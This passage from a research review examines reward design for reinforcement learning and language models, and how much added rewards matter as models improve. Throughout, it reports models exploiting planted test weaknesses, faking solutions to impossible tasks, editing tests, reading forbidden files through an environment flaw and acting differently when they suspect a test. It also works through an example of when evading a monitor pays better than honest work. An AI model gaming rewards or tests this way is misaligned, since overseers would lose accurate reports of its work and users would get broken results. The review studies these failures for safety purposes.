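At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched some copies of the model to the complete tests, which brought the reward much closer to the designer's objective. The share of hacks fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and later to 3%. But the model could still explain the weaknesses of the old tests almost as well as before. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

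Training on the better reward had changed the model's behaviour without removing what it had learned. Comparing 22 steps with 164 probably overstates how much of the speed came from remembering the exploits, because the model had also become more practised at programming in general. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the complete tests from the start and then exposed to the incomplete ones.

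In other copies, Beigi and colleagues repaired two of the three weaknesses and kept training, and the model switched to exploiting the third. This qualifies Thaman's encouraging result on hardened environments. Repairing some weaknesses may stop a finished model from cheating, but a model still in training can learn to exploit the ones that remain.

The experiment covers only programming, and the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves. It shows that training on an exploitable reward can teach a model both how to exploit it and to do so habitually. The main findings follow one model over time, so "more capable" here means having had more training on this particular reward. They don't show whether a generally more capable model would learn to exploit the reward faster.

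### What developers report about newer models

Thaman's 13 models all date from 2024 and 2025. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of that card, Anthropic tested its models on tasks that cannot be solved honestly and counted how often they faked a solution.

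| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Neutral | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Impossible tasks come closer to isolating a model's inclination to cheat, because greater skill can't help it succeed honestly. A model that behaves well has to stop or report that the task is impossible. The newer model faked solutions less often in all four conditions, but the difference may be less certain than it looks. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts, and the models would then differ by three attempts in the first row. Developers also change much more than capability between releases, so the drop doesn't show that capability itself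 reduces hacking.

Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on Thaman's standard tasks, but Opus 4.6, a later model from the same line, faked a solution in almost half the impossible coding tasks. The tests and models differ, but the contrast suggests that a model that never cheats when honest work is easy may still be able to cheat.

Rates in ordinary use are far lower. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to access. Comparing the low rate with the 37.5% doesn't show improvement, because the 37.5% measures faked solutions to tasks chosen because they can't be done, not problems that monitoring found across ordinary work.

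Newer models are also more likely to recognise a test, which makes low rates of cheating harder to interpret. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, investigators judged that in 43% of the audit transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three slightly earlier models were 32% to 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the behaviour, or in which direction. If models cheat less when they suspect a test, they are more inclined to cheat in ordinary use than the tests indicate.

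OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behavior, in which a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded. This resembles the evaluator prediction that Beigi and colleagues saw before their model began to hack, but a model can also use such a prediction to do the task properly. In an update to the card, OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

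### How strong is this evidence?

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that might make AI systems hard to control. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is.

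The rating is based on only two studies. In one, reasoning models gamed their tasks. In the other, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and a few of the models then rewrote their own reward. This happened in less than 1% of cases in new environments, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. Uuk and colleagues rated both studies as ones to generalize from cautiously, because the prompts or the training were artificial.

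The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so it leaves out all the 2026 experiments and the models released since. The later work partly addresses the objection about artificial conditions, because Thaman's tasks resemble ordinary programming work and don't push models towards cheating, yet most of the models cheated sometimes. The later work is less helpful for isolating the effect of capability. The closest comparison is among the trained grid-world models, which differ mainly in size. The larger ones kept the same exploits but didn't clearly use them more.

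## Do stronger systems need fewer added rewards in training?

Developers can drop added rewards and reward only the result, such as a won game, a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. Many now train language models this way on mathematics and programming. If greater capability makes this possible, it would be large-scale evidence for the theory that special rewards matter less as agents improve. But developers have other reasons to drop added rewards, since scoring every step takes computing power, the scores can be wrong, and models can learn to exploit them.

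### Three game-playing systems

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing added for capturing stones or surrounding territory. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

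AlphaGo Zero began as a very weak player and still trained without added rewards, so capability can't be the reason it didn't need them. Self-play helped because one side wins every game, so even two random players produce a training signal. The program also had the exact rules and searched ahead before each move, using a network that estimated the chance of winning from any position. These estimates let it evaluate a move long before the game ended, which is much of what an added reward does for a weaker planner.

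OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained the system with a reward that had 21 terms (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Winning earned each player 5, and destroying an enemy barracks earned 6. They multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, so a barracks destroyed after half an hour earned about 1.3. They modelled these terms loosely on potential-based shaping, but without its guarantee. The system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

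In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only winning and lengthened the agent's discount horizon from three minutes to about an hour. At the start of a 45-minute game, a win at the end then counts for a little under half its full value, compared with less than a millionth under the three-minute horizon.

The agent trained on wins alone learned much more slowly, but it reached a skill rating of 155. A scripted program was rated about 100, and the version that beat the champions was rated 254. A lead of 10 points means winning about 85% of games. The gap between 155 and 254 doesn't measure the value of the added rewards, because the champion version trained for ten months with far more computing power. The experiment shows that an agent can become a capable player by learning from wins alone, and that added rewards make the learning faster. Berner and colleagues kept nearly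 the same reward throughout the main project, so it doesn't show whether the finished player still needed the added rewards.

DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag, a team video game, came closer to solving the optimal reward problem. In *Human-Level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once. Each agent had its own weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and learned to maximise the weighted total, its internal reward. An outer process copied and varied the weights of the agents that won more often. The agents reached a rating of about 1,600, compared with 1,300 for strong human players and 1,050 for average ones. They were still learning from their internal rewards, rather than from winning alone, when they passed the human players.

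### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Developers of language models choose between outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result, and process rewards, which score intermediate steps. If a model works through a problem in five steps and makes a mistake only in the last one, an outcome reward gives the whole solution zero, while a process reward can give credit for the first four steps.

A model can still learn from outcome rewards which steps are good, because good steps appear more often in correct solutions. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

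$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has an $A_i$ of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, there is no difference to learn from.

Outcome rewards work only if the model sometimes succeeds. A group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including a correct answer if the model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, and an 81% chance if it solves it once in ten.

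Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of capability from model size in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used an outcome reward to train four models to produce a particular line from a film, then repeated the training with copies they had first fine-tuned on that line.

| Model | Starting rate | After training | Starting rate if fine-tuned first | After training |
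|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the line, while the smallest learned to produce it after fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 8%. A bigger model is more likely to succeed occasionally at most tasks, but learning from the outcome reward depends on the model's success rate, not its size.

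They then compared an outcome reward with a dense reward, which gives partial credit along the way, on a single competition math problem. The dense reward gave credit for reaching any of five milestones in the solution, and another language model judged whether the answer had reached them.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Outcome reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
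| Fine-tuned on the solution first | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

Partial credit added 82 points for the version that rarely solved the problem and less than one point for the version that often did. The theory predicts this pattern if capability is measured by the starting success rate. But Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, with milestones written for it, and few developers could write milestones for thousands of problems. The starting rate also isn't the only factor, since a rate of about 4% was enough for the film line but not for the mathematics.

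Partial credit could also hold a model back. For the film line, the dense reward depended on how many edits would turn the answer into the line. This reward raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%, but the copy that already knew the line did worse with it than with the outcome reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that the dense reward didn't favor an exact match enough over a near miss.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

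*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known solution or by running tests. The other was for placing the reasoning between the required markers, so even this simple scheme rewarded something besides the outcome. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

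DeepSeek used no learned reward models for these tasks, either for answers or for steps, because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have required a lot of computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the work, adds that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step is correct.

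None of these reasons is that the model had become capable enough to do without added rewards. The closest argument is DeepSeek's hypothesis that human-defined ways of reasoning might limit what a model discovers, which DeepSeek used mainly to justify skipping the usual training on worked examples.

DeepSeek's own experience supports the concern that a model can exploit its reward. DeepSeek wanted to make its later model R1 more helpful on general questions, but it had no simple rule for checking the answers, so it used a learned reward model. The helpfulness reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training.

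DeepSeek also added a reward to fix a fault in R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward was the share of words in the target language, so a text with 80 such words out of 100 scored 0.8. DeepSeek tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, where the mixing got worse during training without the reward. Adding it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find the result easier to read.

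A stronger model might stop needing a hint, but it would still need this term, because readers want an explanation in one language and a correct answer doesn't guarantee one. The term therefore brings the reward closer to the designer's objective. In that sense the "pure" outcome reward was a proxy. It gave a slightly higher coding score but made the language of the explanations less consistent, which DeepSeek cared about.

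Rule-based outcome rewards can also be exploited. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the reference program it was supposed to replace. It could seldom write a working kernel, so the copies were probably the only answers that earned a reward. Comparing answers within a group makes this worse because rarer successes get a larger $A_i$. If only 1 of 16 answers earns a reward, its $A_i$ is 3.87, compared with 1 for each rewarded answer if 8 do.

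The researchers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that was better at the task. It still sometimes rewrote the easy parts of a program and left the computationally demanding ones to the reference code, so they gave zero reward to any answer that used that code. A weak model may therefore need more than an outcome reward, because it learns too little from rare successes and may earn reward only through exploits.

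### Four rewards at three model sizes

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether the best reward changes with model size. Its agents planned trips, using six tools to search for flights, hotels and restaurants. Each plan had to satisfy the user's requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel. The designer's objective is a successful plan, meaning one that meets every constraint.

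Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each first learned from 1,198 successful examples written by a stronger model and then trained with GRPO on 1,000 new requests. They compared four rewards:

- The dense reward adds the share of constraints met to bonuses for meeting all of one kind and for complete success.
- The semi-sparse reward keeps only the bonuses.
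- The success-only reward is 1 for a plan that meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
- The staged reward starts out dense and changes to success-only during training.

For example, a plan that follows all the common-sense rules but meets only half of the user's requirements earns 2.5 under the dense reward, 1 under the semi-sparse one and 0 under the success-only one. The agents then planned 1,000 test trips, with the following success rates:

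| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from staged rewards and the largest from a simple dense one. They also conclude that rewarding success alone isn't enough, because it never produced the best result. The second conclusion seems too strong, because the success-only reward was within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best result at the three sizes, and chance alone could move a success rate measured on 1,000 trips by up to about 3 points either way.

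In these results, the dense reward became, if anything, more useful as models grew. Compared with the success-only reward, it was 0.7 points worse at the smallest size, 0.4 better at the middle size and 1.9 better at the largest. The largest model didn't need the staging, though, and did 3.9 points worse with it than when rewarded for success throughout.

The same models also answered factual questions from seven datasets, using a Wikipedia search tool. They had not trained on these questions, so the results show how the trip training affected their other abilities. The table gives average accuracy.

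| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Dense | Semi-sparse | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

The dense reward made the 7-billion-parameter model best at planning trips, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on questions by 5.2 points, the worst result of any reward. Wu and colleagues think it made the model fit the trip-planning format too closely. But the success-only reward also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points, so too much partial credit can't be the whole explanation. For the smallest model, the staged reward was best for trips and worst for questions. A developer who cares about general ability might choose the semi-sparse reward, which was never the worst on questions and was the only one that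 didn't lower the largest model's accuracy on them.

The paper's comparison of training methods fits the theory better. It includes two variants of GRPO designed to explore more. One discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and the other starts extra attempts from points where the model seems uncertain. At 1.5 billion parameters, these raised the success rate from 30.1% to 36.9% and 37.5%. At 7 billion, plain GRPO reached 62.8% and the variants only about 58%. The variants serve the same purpose as an exploration bonus, although they change how the model samples answers rather than what it is rewarded for. The evidence is slightly less clear because the two smaller models trained on the semi-sparse reward and the largest on the dense one.

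All of these rewards came from exact rules and took almost no extra compute, so the study provides little evidence about the expensive or unreliable step scores that developers often face. Its largest model also had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

### What it costs to score the steps

When no rule can score an intermediate step, a developer can estimate its value by sampling. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each solution at five points and had the model continue four times from each cut. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the estimated chance of success from that point. If 2 of 4 succeed from one cut and 3 of 4 from the next, the text between the cuts earns a reward of 0.25.

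These continuations made up 91% of all the text that the model generated in training. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), the dense reward allowed 50 updates to Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the outcome reward allowed 584. The result of the comparison depends on what the two methods have in equal amounts:

| What was equal | Accuracy with the dense reward, compared with outcome only |
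|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Tokens generated | 14.3 points lower |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |

The loss is smaller at equal training time because computers can generate many continuations at once and don't train on them. Singh, Chen and colleagues found a loss at equal time in all 12 paired runs. In a longer study, they gave each of four kinds of dense reward as much training time as the outcome reward took to use up its budget. Accuracy was 1.1 to 5.2 points lower with the dense rewards than with the outcome reward, although one of the smaller deficits could have been chance.

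Most of the loss came from the computation spent on continuations. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the deficit at equal training time fell to 2.2 points. Replacing the continuations with a learned predictor of success left little harm but brought no large benefit. At equal tokens, one version finished 0.4 points behind the outcome reward and another finished 0.7 points ahead, but both were slightly behind at equal training time.

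Noise in the step scores was a minor problem here, since the randomness of the continuations accounted for only about 4% of the average update's squared size. Giving the scores too much weight was more harmful. In another study with equal numbers of updates, a heavily weighted version lost 12.4 points, although its updates pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the best update. Singh, Chen and colleagues think training optimized this reward too much.

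These results come from small models and short training runs on problems that the models could already solve fairly often. Outcome rewards work best on such problems, and the competition problem in Clay and colleagues' experiment was another one where partial credit could add little. The results don't rule out a benefit from added rewards on tasks where the model almost never succeeds.

### When partial credit is cheap

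Some tasks have a built-in measure of partial credit. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in order. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the right place, provided the model used each one exactly once. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise.

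A random order of eight paragraphs has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being completely right, but on average it puts one paragraph in the right place. The dense reward can therefore be higher for a slightly better guess than for a slightly worse one when the sparse reward is zero for both. With two paragraphs, the rewards are identical because the order is either completely right or completely wrong.

On a separate test of understanding long documents, LLaMA-3.1-8B did about equally well after training with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B did much worse with the sparse one. The models are almost the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. One model may also have been better at the task before training, but we can't tell from the final scores alone.

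Robots offer another case in which help is worth its price. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, trained a classifier to tell a robot's successful attempts from its failures. They then added a reward for situations and actions that are more common in successes:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \log\frac{\text{frequency in successes}}{\text{frequency in failures}}$$

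The logarithm is limited so that no single step can add or subtract too much reward. If a movement occurs in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 1.1. With the percentages reversed, it is about −1.1. The classifier keeps learning as the robot adds new attempts, so nobody has to define progress by hand.

The researchers tested this on a robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters, using four simulated tasks that it initially completed 10% to 30% of the time. With the added reward, the model reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as with the outcome reward alone. The added reward also raised success above 80% on three tasks with a real robot arm, including two on which the outcome reward alone produced no improvement.

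Tsao and colleagues prove that, if actions have predictable effects, any behaviour that is best under the combined reward is also best under the outcome reward. The proof assumes exact visit counts, while the experiments approximate them with a classifier. Still, a designer can sometimes speed up learning without changing the final goal.

The doubled speed was measured in steps taken by the robot, not computing time. That measure suits a real arm, which can make only so many attempts in a day, whereas a language model can write thousands of solutions at once. The doubled speed and the 14.3-point loss are compatible because the robot's attempts are limited and its step scores take little computation, while the language model's step scores use up the available computing time.

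### How much is due to capability?

If capability were the main reason for the move to outcome rewards, an accurate dense reward that needs no extra compute should help small models more than large ones. In the trip-planning study, it didn't. Singh, Chen and colleagues also found that, at equal tokens, the dense reward lost by 8.0, 9.1 and 10.0 points with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The slight increase with size is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on three runs per model, and the tokens used for the continuations would produce a loss at every size anyway.

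Cost and exploits explain more of the choices that developers describe than the idea that strong models don't need help. Either problem could ease while models improve. If someone found a cheap way to check steps, and models couldn't exploit it, developers might go back to process rewards for very strong systems.

Capability does matter because it affects the success rate, but the success rate depends as much on the task as on the model. When Wu and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard requests, it ended with a success rate of 25.9%, compared with 49.9% when they used 1,000 requests of mixed difficulty. Both runs used the staged reward. With only hard requests, successful plans were too rare for the model to learn from, even with partial credit at the start.

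Changing the problems can partly replace an added reward. Singh, Chen and colleagues chose problems that their model was predicted to solve about half the time, and gained 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same number of tokens. The gains appeared mostly when the model was likely to fail more than half of the available problems, so this choice shifted training towards easier ones. The advantage came mainly early in training, and using the outcome reward with a higher initial learning rate scored within half a point of this method. A developer who moves a stronger model to harder problems may find that successes become rare again, and may then need partial credit or easier problems, as with the weaker model.

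## How should reward design change as models improve?

A training reward usually has several terms, and a developer with a new model must decide which to keep. The theory of optimal rewards helps with only some of these decisions.

### Three kinds of reward term

A help term compensates for a limitation in the learner, as the bird's bonus for neglected actions did. An objective term covers something the designer wants, such as not deleting a user's files. A repair term corrects a fault in a proxy, for instance by penalising an exploit that the main score would otherwise reward.

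A designer can sort most reward terms by asking two questions. The first is whether the designer would count the term when judging finished work. If so, it is an objective term. If not, the second question is whether a perfect maximiser of the other terms would still need it. If so, it is a repair term; otherwise, it is a help term.

Only help terms should become unnecessary as models improve. The result that unbounded agents tie assumes that the reward covers the whole objective, so it gives no reason to drop part of that objective. Repair terms compensate for a fault in the score, which a better model doesn't remove and may even find sooner.

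Take a plausible reward for a coding model:

$$\text{reward} = \text{share of tests passed} - \text{length penalty} + \text{step score} - \text{penalty for editing tests}$$

| Term | Kind | As models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | Proxy for a working program | Keep it, and add tests |
| Length penalty | Depends on why it is there | Check the reason again |
| Step score | Help | Remove it once the model often succeeds |
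| Penalty for editing tests | Repair | Keep it until the model can't reach the tests |

The length penalty could belong to any of the three kinds. If users pay for every token, short answers are part of the objective. If the model loses track of long answers, the penalty helps the model. If a judge overrates long answers, the penalty repairs the judge's error. A developer who doesn't record the reason for the penalty won't know later whether they can remove it.

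Even a reward term that represents part of the designer's objective may need to depend on what the model can do. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a token budget that Moonshot AI added to its reward to save computing power. Models trained under a rigid budget often couldn't use extra tokens effectively on hard problems. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with and without the budget, and applied it only to problems that the model solved often enough. On an earlier model, this method shortened answers by 25% to 30% with almost no loss of performance.

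A penalty for editing tests can deter one model but fail to deter a stronger one. Suppose the reward is the fraction of tests that pass, minus 0.5 if a monitor catches the model editing them. Editing makes all the tests pass, and the monitor catches it 90% of the time. A model that can honestly pass 60% of the tests earns 0.6 for honest work and, on average, 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 for cheating. A stronger model might honestly pass 70% but be caught only half the time, so it would earn 0.7 for honest work and 0.75 on average for cheating.

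The developer could instead run the tests from a copy that the model can't change, much as Thaman did when hardening the benchmark environment. This penalty would then no longer be needed as a repair. But if the tests belong to a user who wants them left alone, editing them does harm whether or not it raises the score. In that case, the penalty is also an objective term and should stay.

### Three ways to handle help terms

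A developer can remove help on a schedule, rewrite it as a potential, or search for the best reward again with each new model.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, tested schedules on a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet. The arm first trained on a dense reward that gave it credit for early progress, and then switched to a reward closer to the task itself. These are averages over eight runs:

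| Training reward | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Dense reward, then an early switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward, then a switch twice as late | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Early switch, with a potential added | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The early switch did best, and waiting twice as long lost most of the gain in peak success. The runs varied a lot, so the exact differences are uncertain. The best timing also depended on the rewards. Of two sets written by a language model, the same early switch raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one and only from 0.145 to 0.207 with the other.

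Moonshot changed the reward weights on a schedule while training Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several copies of a model. The main reward was for completing the task. A second reward, for starting copies, kept the model from doing everything itself. But the model could collect it by starting many copies with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot used a third reward for subtasks that the copies finished. In the terms used here, the second reward is help and the third repairs a fault in the second. Moonshot reduced the weights of both to zero during training, and the third was no longer needed once the second was gone.

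Schedules need few resources to run but are easy to mistime. One that removes help after 1,000 training steps may suit one model but be far too slow for a successor that needs only 100 steps to reach the same skill. A schedule tied to the success rate should carry over better. For example, the developer could fade out the step score as the share of solved problems rises from 10% to 50%. The help would return if the developer moved to harder problems and the success rate fell.

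A potential never has to be phased out, but every intermediate state needs a score, and a poor score can mislead a partly trained model. In the robot experiment, the potential came from value estimates that the agent had learned under the dense reward. Wu, Zheng and colleagues warn that such estimates can be stale or noisy when the switch happens, and adding them removed most of the gain in final success.

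In language model training, adding a potential to the reward may also have no effect. Developers commonly set the discount factor to 1, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes. If the potential also ends at zero, the added rewards sum to the same total for every answer to a given problem. Plain GRPO compares only the totals of different answers, so adding the same amount to each changes nothing. The potential can help only if training gives credit to each step separately.

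A simpler safeguard is to make the reward for reasoning steps depend on the final result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a coding method, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reasoning score depends on how the program runs. This makes it harder for a model to earn that score with plausible reasoning and a broken program, but a model that never produces a working program gets no help from the score.

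Repeating the search for a reward as the model improves comes closest to the optimal reward problem. Wu, Zheng and colleagues copy the learner partway through training, train each copy briefly with a different reward, and compare the copies on the same measure of success. With 5 checkpoints, 3 rewards and 200 updates per copy, the search takes 3,000 extra updates. Running each comparison four times to reduce the effect of chance would take 12,000.

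These comparisons were unreliable while the robot was weak, because it hadn't yet reached the situations where the rewards differ. Testing on a small model to save money carries a similar risk, since a larger model may need a different reward. The search for a reward also needs a better measure than the reward itself. If a developer chooses a coding reward by how many visible tests the model passes, the winner may be the reward that best teaches the model to edit tests.

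For most reward terms added to help an agent learn, a schedule tied to its success rate seems the best default. Searching for a new reward makes sense when a model suddenly becomes able to use a different strategy, as the fishing agent did once it had time to catch fish.

### Treating the written reward as a clue

None of this corrects a proxy that misses part of what the designer wants. Several methods try to limit the damage by not assuming that the written reward fully captures the designer's objective.

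Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017, treats the reward as evidence about the objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) summarises it as inferring what the designer intended from the proxy reward and the setting it was written for. Suppose a designer rewards a robot mower for cut grass after testing it in gardens without flowers. The reward doesn't mention flowers, but that is little evidence about whether they matter, because the test gardens had none. If a shortcut through a flower bed saves time worth 1, and the mower thinks there is a 20% chance that the flowers are worth 10, it should go around. If it wrongly put that chance at 5%, it would take the shortcut however well it planned.

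In an assistance game, the agent and a person share one reward, but at first only the person knows what it depends on. The agent can learn this by watching and working with the person. Because its reward depends on what the person really wants, the agent gains nothing by fooling them, whereas a model in ordinary training from human feedback can gain by fooling its raters.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built such a game in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. A simulated person working alone took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With an assistant that predicted the person's actions and planned ahead, the person took 158 actions and the two completed 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's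 help.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly helped. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and earned penalties, so it learned to build almost nothing. Two obstacles to using assistance games more widely are that the assistant must plan under this much uncertainty and that it needs an accurate model of how people behave. In effect, the designer replaces a guess about the reward with guesses about people and their possible goals, which can also be wrong.

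### Limits on how far training moves the model

A cheaper and very common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. As Wang and colleagues describe it, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model $\pi$ closer to it. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

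How much this protects the designer depends on the starting model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and all answers earn the same reward except an exploit, which earns 1 more. If the starting model uses the exploit in 0.1% of its answers, the trained model uses it in about 0.7%. If a stronger starting model already uses it in 5%, the trained model uses it in 28%. A developer who keeps the old $\beta$ for a new model may therefore get much less protection.

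ORPO, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, instead limits changes in the situations an agent reaches and the actions it takes there. In their tests, it did better than the starting policy on the true objective in four of five tasks and slightly worse in the epidemic task. But ORPO's setting was chosen using the true objective, which a designer with only a proxy can't do.

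### Training against many possible rewards

Liu and colleagues assume that the proxy and the objective have a known correlation $r$ across the starting policy's behaviour. Many rewards fit that description, and they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true objective is among these rewards and the agent stays within situations and actions that the starting policy covers, then

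$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

where $g$ is the gain in proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. Both gains are in standard deviations.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2 guarantee a true gain of at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If harder training raises the proxy gain to 3 but also raises $\chi^2$ to 25, the guaranteed gain falls to 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The agent has tripled its proxy gain by moving to where the known correlation is weaker evidence about the objective.

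Liu and colleagues tested this on three tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, as well as on a tomato-watering grid world and a language model. The scores below are relative to the starting policy, which scores 0. The worst case is the expected score under the least favourable reward that fits the assumed correlation.

| Task | True objective, ORPO | True objective, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
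|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The method improved the worst case in every task, as expected, since it optimises for that. In three of the five tasks it also reduced performance on the true objective. All the worst cases are still below zero, the score the designer would get by keeping the starting policy. In practice the agents usually did better than the starting policy, but the method did not guarantee this.

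The assumed correlation also matters a lot, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. Among the values up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced an agent that beat the starting policy on the true objective.

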